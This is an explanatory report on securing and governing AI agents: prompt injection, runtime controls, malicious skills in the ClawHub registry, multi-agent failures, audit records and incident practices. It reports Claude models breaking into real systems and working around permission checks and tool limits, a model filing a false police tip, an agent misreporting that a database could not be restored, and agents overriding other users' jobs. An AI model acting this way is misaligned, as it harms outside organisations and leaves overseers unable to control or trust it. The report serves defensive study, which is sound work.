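Training models on more attacks can make agents easier to hijack, as in the research Zorz (2026) describes in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. A large collection may contain the same attack thousands of times, so developers need different kinds of attacks more than a large number of them.

### Safeguards at the point of action

Some safeguards try to keep untrusted text from influencing the agent's actions. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions two from Microsoft. Spotlighting sets untrusted input apart so that the model can recognise it, but still relies on the model to respond properly. FIDES uses information-flow control, in which software labels data by origin and keeps the label as the data moves. If an account number came from an email, a fixed rule can block any payment to it, however persuasive the email was.

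EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* reports that no attack succeeded against one such design on a benchmark for groups of agents. On another benchmark, the share of tasks that agents completed was 3.2 percentage points lower than with safeguards applied to each agent separately. For the procurement agent, the rule would also block a supplier's genuine change of bank account until someone confirms it by phone.

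Policy checks outside the model evaluate the action itself. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that checks inside the agent's own process are the weakest kind, because one fault or one hurried change by the same team can disable both the agent and its safeguard. They also point out that permission to use the payment system is too coarse, so the check has to cover the recipient and the amount.

Human approval makes most sense for actions that are costly or hard to reverse. The agencies suggest approval by several agents when the stakes are moderate, and by a person as well when they are high. Using several agents may give less protection than it seems, because some attack strategies work across multiple model families, as Dziemian and colleagues found. For a payment, the person should see the account number and amount taken directly from the pending tool call, because a hijacked agent can hide the problem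 if it writes the summary.

Limits on spending and steps can work even when an attack goes undetected. A limit of €5,000 per payment is not enough by itself, because an attacker could trigger twenty payments of €4,900 and take €98,000. If the company adds a daily limit of €20,000, only four of those payments go through. A limit of, say, 30 tool calls per invoice would stop an agent that is stuck in a loop. It would also help against what the agencies call sponge attacks, which deliberately use up a system's computing capacity.

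The agencies recommend keeping earlier versions of an agent so that operators can roll back to one that behaved well. This does not undo what the agent has already done, so the company also needs backups that the agent cannot delete. Lemkin could recover a database, but a company cannot take back data that an attacker has read. Actions that cannot be undone therefore need a check beforehand, while backups may be enough for many of the others.

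### The Agent Control Standard

Companies that want these checks often have to build them separately for each agent platform. The Agent Control Standard (ACS) is meant to make them portable. According to Forkast, the security company Zenity originally developed it. Fogel (2026), whose company Pillar is a founding contributor, dates the public release of version 0.1.0 to 27 May 2026. In September, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced that it had received the standard as a donation.

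The standard is based on hooks, which are points where the agent platform pauses and submits the next step to a policy program. According to CIO Influence, a hook fires when an agent receives input, calls a tool, moves from planning to execution, stores a memory, runs code or calls on another agent. The program allows, denies or modifies the step before it reaches a live system.

For the procurement agent, a hook on memory could reject the note about skipping phone checks because it came from a supplier. A hook on tool calls could deny a payment to an unverified account. A policy could use "modify" to remove contract prices from an email before it goes to a rival supplier.

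BriefGlance's *Agent Control Standard Unveils Open Framework for AI Agent Governance* names three layers. Instrument covers hooks and policy enforcement, Trace covers records of what agents do, and Inspect covers an up-to-date inventory of agents. OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* says the controls should work across agent frameworks, so a company could write its payment rules once and keep them if it changed platforms.

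Microsoft has a separate project with the same initials, the *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, which it describes as a module of its Agent Governance Toolkit. In Microsoft's ACS, the policy engine only makes decisions, and the software that runs the agent has to enforce them. The engine always returns the same decision for the same input, and it denies the action if something goes wrong. It keeps no memory between decisions, so a daily spending limit would work only if the software supplied the day's running total.

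Hooks protect only the paths that pass through them. In EchoLeak, the data left when the employee's browser loaded an image, so a policy that checked only tool calls would have missed it. In one of the IDEsaster attacks, the data also left through the editor's own request for a file. Anthropic found that its model sometimes worked around broken permission checks, so the agent must also have no other way to act when a hook fails.

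There is not yet good evidence of how much either ACS reduces harm. Both are specifications, so their effect will depend on the policies companies write and how completely platforms install the hooks.

### Five primitives for controlling a running agent

In August 2026, Oswal and Cadeddu proposed five "primitives", or basic functions, for governing agents at runtime. They derived these by asking what a company must know before it permits an action and what it must be able to prove afterwards.

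| Primitive | Question | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Does this agent exist, and does the company know about it? | An agent that someone set up privately escapes every other control |
| Identity | What is it, provably? | A program can pose as the procurement agent |
| Governance | May it do this? | The company learns of a bad payment only after making it |
| Attestation | What happened, in a form outsiders can check? | In a dispute, others have to take the operator's word |
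| Supply chain | What is it made of, and has that changed? | A compromised agent passes all the other checks |

Oswal and Cadeddu argue that none of the five can replace another. An identity system, for example, cannot find an agent that never logs in. They do not claim the list is complete.

The system's most distinctive feature is how it handles actions nobody anticipated. It refuses any action that no policy permits and records the attempt. If the procurement agent tries to issue a refund and the company has never defined refunds, an administrator sees the attempt and can write a rule for it. The system keeps one record per type of action rather than one per attempt, because a refused agent may retry often enough to fill the database. Administrators can also revoke an agent's access, and the system checks for revocation at every request.

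The design has the usual drawbacks of live checks, and each agent needs another program alongside it to manage its identity. If the control system fails, the agents stop rather than act unchecked. Oswal and Cadeddu say that simpler checks inside the agent are enough if it has a small, fixed set of actions, deals with no outside parties and will never have to prove its conduct to others. A meeting-room booking agent might qualify, but the procurement agent would not.

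Their company sells such a system, and the paper reports experience from building it rather than measured results. The system runs in a few private pilots. Two of the primitives are only partly in place, because the system cannot yet search for unknown agents and does not check an agent's components.

### Assuming that the model will be fooled

Both standards and the five primitives are based on the argument that a company should assume the model will sometimes be fooled and limit the consequences. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list for LLM applications, recommends "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and putting enforceable controls around it. Michael Bargury of Zenity similarly says the task is to limit what a fooled agent can reach.

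The test results support the assumption that some attacks will succeed. No developer has shown a model that resists every attack, and an attacker who can send many emails needs only one to work. The damage depends on what the agent can do, which the company can control more directly than the model's internal reasoning. Limiting what the agent can do also reduces the damage from mistakes that no attacker caused. For example, a daily spending limit applies to a misread invoice as well as to fraud.

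One objection is that adding more gates cannot make an agent secure, and that companies should concentrate on detecting and repairing failures. The mathematical proof that NIST announced in 2026 gives this view some support because it favours continuous monitoring and updating. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument also gives it some support, because if no fixed policy can stop every false claim without also blocking legitimate requests, another gate will mostly replace some errors with others.

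Gates can also fail in ways that are hard to detect. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that one of their own components, which was supposed to verify records, verified none for fifty days while reporting that it was ready.

A safeguard against misuse can weaken protection against prompt injection, and this seems to have happened with Anthropic's Fable 5.1. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a request as possible hacking, they redirect it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through it. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly led to a hijacking. The classifiers may have redirected the most dangerous attacks, however, so this is not a fair comparison of the two models. The switch also made no clear difference on Gray Swan's fixed set of attacks.

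The reply is that the objection applies mainly to gates that have to detect an attack. A spending limit or read-only access doesn't depend on detection, so it holds even when every classifier is wrong. Repair starts only after something has failed, which is acceptable for a badly drafted email that nobody has sent but too late for a leaked contract.

Feedback also depends partly on gates, because refused actions are some of the best information a company has about what its agents try to do. The agencies recommend prioritizing reviews of cases where a guardrail was triggered or a person refused an action.

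Containment alone is not enough. If nobody monitors a procurement agent with a daily spending limit of €20,000, it could lose €20,000 every day until someone checks the accounts.

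## Risks from connected agents, tools and registries

A daily spending limit contains the damage from one procurement agent, but the company may also have a payment agent that acts on that agent's messages and a reporting agent that copies its figures. Ecosystem risks arise from connections like these rather than from any single component. Each agent may work as its developer intended, so an engineer who tests them one at a time might find nothing to fix.

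### Fake tools and malicious skills

Agents often get their tools from public registries, where almost anyone can publish. In tool squatting, an attacker publishes a malicious tool under a legitimate tool's name or a similar one. Unlike packages bundled before release, such a tool can reach the agent while it is running, after the developer's checks are over.

The best-documented case involves OpenClaw, an open-source agent that went viral in early 2026, and ClawHub, the public registry where its users share skills. A skill is a text file of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a request matches the skill's description. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), publishing a skill required only the text file and an account more than a week old.

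The security company Koi checked every skill on ClawHub at the start of the year. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) reports that 341 of the 2,857 skills were malicious, and that 335 of those apparently came from one campaign. Many posed as cryptocurrency or YouTube tools, and 29 had names resembling ClawHub's own. The attack usually went like this:

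1. A user installs what looks like a useful skill, such as a wallet tracker with professional documentation.
2. A "Prerequisites" section in the documentation says that the skill needs another program.
3. On Windows, a link leads to a password-protected archive, which antivirus software cannot look inside. On a Mac, the user is supposed to paste a script into the terminal.
4. The program steals passwords, login keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

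In this pattern, the skill contained only instructions and links, not the malware itself. The theft also required a registry that listed the skill and a person or agent that trusted it. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, adds that nothing separated a skill from the agent's authority, so an installed skill gained control over the agent's identity.

Later counts differ considerably. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* cites an Antiy CERT analysis that had found at least 1,184 malicious skills by 5 February, all from twelve accounts. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) examined an April copy of the registry.

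| Date in 2026 | Skills on ClawHub | Malicious skills found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early February (Koi) | 2,857 | 341 | 12% |
| 16 February (Koi) | Over 10,700 | 824 | About 8% |
| 20 April (*From Instructions to Exploits*) | 66,157 | 627 | About 1% |

The registry grew quickly, and the April figure includes only skills that the researchers confirmed by hand, so the falling share is not evidence that attackers gave up. By 15 July, all but 23 of those 627 had disappeared from ClawHub's public records.

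These are counts of listings, not victims, but there is some evidence that people were harmed. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a June CERT-EU summary of a separate compromise, in which a skill called "DeepSeek-Claw" tricked developers and agents into running malicious installation steps.

OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus scanners, check published skills and rescan them daily, according to *SoK* (2026). This probably helps against the attacks seen so far. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared 12 detection tools and found that VirusTotal ranked near the top on malicious skills from real registries, about 86% of which used the fake-prerequisite trick, but near the bottom on a broader set. The researchers generated most of the broader set themselves, so the result shows which attacks could get through rather than how common they are.

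*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that ClawHub's three scanners gave conflicting results for 23,702 of the 61,990 skills they had all checked. In a smaller sample, the scanners flagged between 22% and 61% of the skills that human reviewers thought needed a closer look. User ratings are also little help, because about 78% of skills had no stars or comments, and the attackers in February had inflated their own ratings and download counts.

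The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend that organisations restrict agents to an approved list of tools and versions. Under this restriction, the procurement agent could not install a currency converter just because the description looks right.

### Forged messages, shared memory and overload

Agents that work together must rely on one another's messages. An attacker with access to the connection could read or alter a message, or pose as one of the agents. They could also record a genuine message and send it again. If a procurement agent sends "pay invoice 118", a replayed copy could trigger a second payment because its signature would still be valid.

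The agencies recommend mutual TLS, in which both sides of a connection prove their identity, along with signed commands and checks that each message is intact and fresh. For example, the payment agent might reject any message number it has already received. These measures show who sent a message and that it is new, but they cannot show that its content is true, so a procurement agent that has been fooled will still sign a false approval.

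With shared memory, an attacker doesn't have to forge a message. The false note about skipping phone checks, for example, would mislead every agent that reads it. If three agents then repeat the note, an employee may mistake this for independent confirmation. According to *SoK*, agents that write their own skills may also use a malicious skill as a template and copy the harmful part into new ones. The new skills could remain after the registry deletes the original.

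Agents can also overload one another by accident. If each agent splits an unclear task in two and hands both halves on, one task becomes 1,024 after ten rounds. The company needs one limit for the whole task, shared by all its subtasks. A limit on each agent's handoffs would not help much, because each agent makes only two.

### How a false message gets through

Suppose the procurement agent announces a new bank account for a supplier, and the announcement is false. Three other agents receive it, each of them catches half of all false messages, and one objection is enough to stop the payment. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that the message passes all three is:

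0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, or 12.5%

If the agents share one blind spot and always fail together, the chance that they all fail is 50%, the same as with a single agent. With ten agents, the chance drops to about 0.1% if they fail independently but stays at 50% if they always fail together.

The calculation assumes that every agent examines the original message and is equally good at spotting false ones. Real groups will usually fall between full independence and always failing or succeeding together. If the three agents fail or succeed together in half of cases and act independently in the rest, about 31% of false messages get through. More could get through if an agent checks less carefully because another has already approved the message.

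*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that agents in a group make independent choices. In the experiment, groups of nine agents sent requests to two services, A and B. To finish all eight jobs, a group had to send at least six requests to A and at least two to B. When all nine agents in a group saw the same number in their prompts, 17 of 24 groups running on the model Sol sent every request to A, and no group finished more than six jobs. When each agent saw a different number, nine of the 24 groups finished all eight.

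Across all groups, A received almost the same share of requests in both conditions, so the average agent's choices would not have revealed the problem. The experiment shows that agents with the same model and input can behave almost like one agent, but it did not test whether agents catch false messages. Using different models should help only partly, because some prompt injections work on several model families.

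### Teams in which nobody takes responsibility

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether a team of agents makes the same safety choices as a single agent running on the same model. In their basic team, a project manager agent divided the work among eight coder agents, which could not message one another. They ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models.

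In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the experiment measured which goal the agents would sacrifice. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people. At $4,000 for each patient treated and $500 for each one discharged, the average cost would be at least $1,445.

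The teams' programs missed more sepsis cases than a single agent's did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for the other two models. More capable models did not always have larger gaps, though. When the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17.

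The researchers' main explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a shared problem to somebody else. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task. The link was weaker for the recommender. The researchers did not assign the behaviours at random, so the analysis does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

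The remedies further support the explanation. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file, often helped. The most reliable remedy combined this with a written safety specification from the manager. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. This result raises doubts about the joint guidance's recommendation that agents cross-check one another's outputs.

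The study covers only Claude models and tasks with incompatible goals. A team that treated fewer patients also spent less, so the result partly reflects a different choice between two stated goals. Still, a company that had tested only the single agent would have misjudged what the team would choose.

### Agents that work for different people

Agents may also serve people who want different things. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared one coordinator that served everybody with teams in which each person had their own agent. The study used up to five models and 77 scenarios in four settings, each with a shared resource that could not satisfy everyone.

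The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could message one another. The clinic figures are the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing theirs. The other figures are percentages of the best achievable result.

| Shared resource | One coordinator | Separate agents | A change that helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | 64% | 30% | Adding a lead agent to set priorities |
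| Queue for merging code before a deadline | 92% | 81% | Telling every agent the order of priority |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | Stricter instructions to book patients the same day |

In the computing task, many agents did nothing, and the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four to sixteen agents. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so a good group score can hide harm to a member.

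In the fourth setting, agents placed a group food order or booked a trip, and one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but had it in context when ordering in only 47–67% of runs.

The researchers then reran failed attempts with Opus 5. The agents honoured the request in 46% of unchanged reruns, and in 47% when only a lead agent could check out. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the rate to 73%.

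More communication does not always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better without direct messages, although they could still coordinate through shared patient notes. Shared memory can therefore be a safeguard, though it can also spread errors.

The coordinator sees everyone's requests, an advantage that may be hard to reproduce in practice. Two competing suppliers, for example, would probably not let one agent read both of their price limits.

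### Who can fix a problem between organisations

A company can appoint a lead for its own agents but not for a supplier's. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) bases a framework on this difference. The paper was written for Australia's industry department, which published it in August without committing the government to any policy.

The framework has three tiers, based on how much governance the agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent, as when the procurement and payment agents belong to the same company. That organisation can change permissions, require a common log or shut the whole system down.

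Under federated governance, several organisations agree on rules for a shared environment. For example, a company's procurement agent might buy through a marketplace that checks the identity of suppliers' agents. The company can follow the rules and press for better ones, but it cannot inspect or repair a supplier's agent. The organisations' incentives may also conflict, since a supplier gains from a higher price.

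In an open environment, agents interact through public infrastructure that no central authority governs. The company can limit what the procurement agent may do when negotiating with an unknown agent on the internet, or it can decide not to take part. Other controls depend on public infrastructure and collective action.

Reid and colleagues identify who can act on each risk, which most taxonomies do not. They cover only some risks and leave out dealings between two consumers' agents. The tiers are most useful before deployment, because a safeguard that works inside the company may not be available at the next tier.

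An earlier workshop organised by RAND, Schmidt Sciences and Palo Alto Networks covered some of the missing infrastructure. *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025) groups the workshop's proposals under three aims: protecting agents from attackers, protecting users' assets and goals from the agents they use, and protecting other systems from malicious agents.

They propose a common way to verify an agent's identity, separate from any reputation score. Each marketplace could then rate agents in its own way, and an agent would keep its identity if a marketplace closed. They also call for open communication protocols with built-in security, and an inventory of each agent's components. Palo Alto Networks' *Securing AI Agents* notes that the lack of a common system of identifiers for models is an obstacle to such inventories.

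Another proposal is to make agents disposable. A company would start a fresh copy of the procurement agent from a trusted template for each job and delete it afterwards. A poisoned note in the agent's own memory would be deleted with it, but one in a shared database would remain. Anything useful the agent had learned would also be lost unless the company stored it safely elsewhere.

Workshop participants repeatedly asked for a standard test environment, because researchers who use different simulated systems cannot easily compare defences. The report does not rank the proposals and labels several as open problems, so it is more a research agenda than a set of controls that a company could install.

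### Examining one handoff

The agencies recommend system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for finding problems that tests of single components miss. STPA treats accidents as failures of control and is used to find unsafe interactions, even between components that work as designed.

An analyst first names the losses to avoid, such as paying a criminal, and then draws a diagram of who controls what and what feedback comes back. In the procurement system, one control action is the message "pay this invoice" from the procurement agent to the payment agent. STPA considers four ways in which a control action can be unsafe:

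| Way it can be unsafe | Example for "pay this invoice" |
|---|---|
| It is missing when needed | A supplier of essential parts never gets paid |
| It happens when it should not | The invoice carries a new bank account that nobody has confirmed |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The message arrives after an employee has cancelled the invoice |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | A monthly payment continues after the contract has ended |

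The analyst then looks for causes. Perhaps the account went unconfirmed because the procurement agent is told to leave bank details to the payment agent, while the payment agent is told that all invoices it receives have been checked. The money then goes to the wrong place even though both agents follow their instructions.

The remedy is to add a rule to the connection that the payment agent may pay only accounts confirmed in the finance department's register. A named employee is responsible for the register. If the confirmation is missing, the payment agent must return the invoice and the procurement agent must tell someone. Without that feedback, the rule could cause the missing payment in the table's first row.

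Asking four questions about each handoff is easier to manage than working through a list of 193 multi-agent threats, but the answers depend on what the analysts can imagine. The diagram can also go out of date when agents choose new tools or create helper agents. A company could limit this problem by requiring a new analysis before an agent gains a connection that lets it move money. For past incidents, the agencies recommend a related method called CAST, which looks for causes across the whole system.

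### Whether agents add anything new

Engineers dealt with replayed messages, overloaded services and cascading errors long before AI agents existed. Koi describes skills as "just software with a trust wrapper", and Guo and colleagues found good evidence for this. One malicious skill posed as a calculator and gave attackers remote control, using code that did the same thing as an earlier malicious Python package, with only the attacker's address changed.

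Others see a bigger change. Palo Alto Networks calls some of the problems "fundamentally new", and the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) argues that existing security frameworks were not designed for them. Palo Alto Networks sells security products and the Forum is an industry body, but the Future of Life Institute (2026) makes a similar point from outside the industry. It warns that when components are certified separately, a system can be approved even though its agents cause harm together while each follows its own rules. CNAS's *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that many of the questions are old but agents add distinct challenges.

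The familiar view fits most known attacks. It also fits the failed food orders, where an agent acted on outdated information. Database engineers know this kind of error well, and a simple mechanical check prevented many of the failures.

It fits the sepsis experiment less well. Agents in the teams sometimes noticed that patients would come to harm, then explained it away or left it to another agent. People in organisations do this, but ordinary programs do not. The remedy, putting someone in charge, was also one that a manager might try. Plain-language instructions also create new targets. Guo and colleagues found a few skills that attacked the agent's identity or its order of priorities instead of the computer it ran on.

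A company should start with the familiar measures, because they address the attacks that criminals already use. These measures do not replace tests of the whole group of agents, so even if the procurement agent has passed its tests alone, the company still has to test it with the payment agent connected.

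## Tracing actions and assigning responsibility

Agents that have passed all their tests will still sometimes pay the wrong account. Accountability risk is the danger that the company then can't find out what went wrong and who is responsible. This involves four questions that people often treat as one: what happened, which component caused it, who authorised it, and who must answer for it.

Tracing an agent's action to its cause may not show who authorised it or who must answer for it. Suppose a false note in an agent's memory leads it to send a fraudster €4,000 meant for a supplier. An employee authorised payment of the invoice, but nobody authorised the change of bank account. The supplier is still waiting for its money and will expect an answer from the company, not from the employee or the agent's developer.

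### Why the questions are hard to answer

Delegation makes it hard to see who authorised an action. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that agents may start secondary tasks or create sub-agents in ways that operators cannot always see. If a payment request passes through three agents, the payment system may identify only the last one. Giving each agent its own identity shows which agent submitted the request, but not who originally asked for the payment.

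An agent may act differently when given the same prompt again, so a single rerun is weak evidence of what caused an action. But if the agent pays the wrong account in 14 of 20 reruns with a particular note in its memory, and in none of 20 without it, the note is very probably a cause.

Researchers can also edit a record before rerunning it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four tests in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. When Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 an edited transcript with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model kept attacking, so the false instruction cannot fully explain the behaviour.

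Scattered logs make it hard to establish what happened. Maria's request may be in a chat log, the sub-agent's reasoning on the agent platform, and the transfer in the bank's records. If the clocks on two of these systems differ by a minute, a payment can appear to come before its approval. Tools may also act outside the system the company monitors. For example, if a payment tool automatically retries a transfer, the agent's log will contain one call while the bank's records contain two payments.

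The agencies add that agents' logs are large and repetitive. For a single procurement agent, storing the log is manageable, but finding the relevant entry is harder. If the agent makes 1,000 tool calls a week and the scaffolding saves 20,000 tokens of context for each, at about four characters per token, the log grows by 80 megabytes a week, or about 4 gigabytes a year.

Logs cannot show who is accountable for an action. The agencies advise organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies, and organisations have to do this before anything goes wrong.

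### A record of one payment

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) lists what a report on a compromised agent should contain, based on input from 23 experts. The sample record below takes most of its fields from that list and adds a shared task number and a named owner.

On 14 October, Maria asks the procurement agent to pay invoice 118. The agent hands the job to a payment sub-agent, which calls the payment tool, and the money goes to a fraudster.

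| Field | Entry | What the company cannot answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Task number | 7731, repeated in every system's log | What happened: nobody can reliably match the entries |
| Human request | 09:02, Maria: "Pay invoice 118" | Who authorised it: the agent seems to have started the payment itself |
| Delegation chain | Maria → procurement agent → payment sub-agent; one payment of up to €5,000, expires at 10:00 | Who authorised it: nobody can check whether the sub-agent stayed within its limits |
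| Memory reads and writes | Read note 52, "new account ends in 907", which the agent wrote on 3 March from an email | Which component caused it: the model or the payment tool may get the blame |
| Versions | The model, standing instructions and tools in use | Which component caused it: nobody can rerun the task under the same conditions |
| Tool call and response | Pay €4,000 to the account ending in 907; the bank confirms at 09:04 | What happened: a request does not prove that money moved |
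| Autonomy | By design, no approval needed below €5,000; in practice, nobody approved | Who authorised it: a skipped check looks the same as one that never existed |
| Named owner | Head of procurement | Who must answer for it |

With the full record, investigators can trace the payment to note 52 and then to the email of 3 March. They can delete the note and stop the agent from accepting bank details by email. If the memory entry were missing, they might replace the payment tool, even though it carried out the sub-agent's instruction correctly.

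The scaffolding and the bank should write these entries, because an agent's own account may be false. Replit's agent, for example, wrongly told Jason Lemkin that he could not restore his database. The agencies recommend using several independent monitoring systems to compare agents' reports with system logs, and having a person review any request to delete logs. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows what a reporting scheme covers could design an attack that would not appear in the reports.

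### The false tip to Philadelphia police

Even a complete record is of little use if nobody examines it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which the company published on 9 October, describes four kinds of action that Claude models took during testing and internal use:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
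- working around a token or fee that restricted access to data
- using link-shortening services to get around the limits of a tool for fetching webpages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. It did not name most of the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

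In one case, the organisation behind the agent identified itself. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on an assignment to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam and nobody forwarded it to the police, who later found it in the website's records.

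Anthropic told the police about the false tip on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*), 81 days after it was sent. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, relays a report that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip. If so, Anthropic told the police within about 19 days of discovering it, and most of the delay was in detecting the tip.

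Three of the four questions have fairly clear answers here. A model submitted a false tip. Anthropic had authorised it to perform tasks on real webpages, though presumably not to contact the police about a murder. Anthropic is accountable for the tip because it made the model and ran the exercise. The cause is less clear, because the model showed poor judgement but the assignment also put it on real websites that no one had chosen for the exercise.

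Anthropic's search for more serious incidents shows why detection can take so long. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three break-ins. The scan missed a set of transcripts that Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluation group. One of those transcripts recorded a fourth break-in, from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, which flagged 9.2 million (about 2%), and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, although a model that reviews transcripts of related models may share their blind spots.

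Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, explains that Anthropic looked for less serious cases only after it had searched for severe ones. A search for break-ins could easily miss an action taken through a web form. Rijo also notes that the October report doesn't give the number of incidents found or transcripts reviewed, so outsiders cannot work out how often such actions occur.

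Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring tools work reliably. Anthropic says the tools blocked every case in the report, but it already knew about all of those cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an earlier safeguard that blocks a model if it tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gains internet access. That safeguard would probably not have stopped the Philadelphia tip, because the exercise deliberately used real websites.

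### Dividing responsibility among developer, vendor and operator

Responsibility is harder to assign when different organisations make the model, build the surrounding system and run that system. In the four break-ins, the models were Anthropic's and an outside partner had built the tests.

In another case, described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, its normal practice at the time, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic includes in its general releases.

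Afterwards, each organisation dealt with the part it controlled. Anthropic studied the model's behaviour, and AISI stopped enabling internet access by default. Dividing the repairs this way is sensible, but an affected outsider still wouldn't know whom to contact.

In their joint guidance, the agencies tell operators to assign responsibility for errors clearly, but not how to share it with the developer. They address their advice on building in logs to developers and vendors, and their advice on monitoring to vendors and operators. A company that buys an agent with poor logs may therefore be unable to explain a payment, even if it monitors everything it can see. The purchase contract should specify what the agent will record and who may read those records after an incident.

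One workable rule is that the organisation running the agent answers to outsiders first, then recovers its costs from the developer or vendor if either caused the fault. That organisation chose the task and can usually stop the agent. A supplier owed €4,000, for example, should not have to find out whether the error came from the model, the scaffolding or a note the agent read.

Outsiders may not know that an agent was involved. In one of the break-ins, Claude published a software package that ended up on 15 real systems. One was a security company's malware scanner, which let Claude obtain and use the company's credentials. Fortune (2026) reports that none of the affected organisations had noticed the intrusions disclosed in July before Anthropic contacted them.

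### The October 2026 incident practices

NIST, NSA and CISA wrote their ten incident practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though companies that deploy such agents may also use them. The table compares the practices with what happened in the Philadelphia case.

| Stage | Practices | The Philadelphia case |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Put technical controls in place; 2. Prepare the organisation and its staff to respond | The agent worked on randomly selected webpages, while the practices favour a strict list of permitted sites |
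| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Check and secure the monitors | Anthropic reportedly took more than two months to find the tip |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence; 6. Limit and shut down unwanted activity | Anthropic reviewed transcripts and suspended live internet access |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting agents | Access stays off until Anthropic confirms that its new tools work |
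| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. Notify the government; 10. Share information publicly | Anthropic told the police, briefed the White House and published a report |

All ten practices are voluntary, but some of the detailed advice is demanding. For example, organisations should run incident drills, be able to stop an agent quickly, and assume that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

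An "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit limits the operator has set to restrict the task or keep people in control. An event can qualify even if nobody outside the organisation is harmed. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident but did not become one.

An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. The definition of an SI control incident probably applies if the procurement agent bypasses its €5,000 limit on its own to finish a task. If a supplier's email tricks the agent into paying a fraudster, the payment is not primarily an SI control incident, because the attacker gave the instruction.

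Investigators need good records to distinguish attacks from failures of control. If the scaffolding did not save the context, they may be unable to tell whether an email contained a malicious instruction.

The Philadelphia tip is also a borderline case. Anthropic had told the model to perform tasks on webpages, so the tip counts only if it broke an implied limit and was "significant". The three US agencies leave each organisation to set its own severity scores for now and list common scores as future work.

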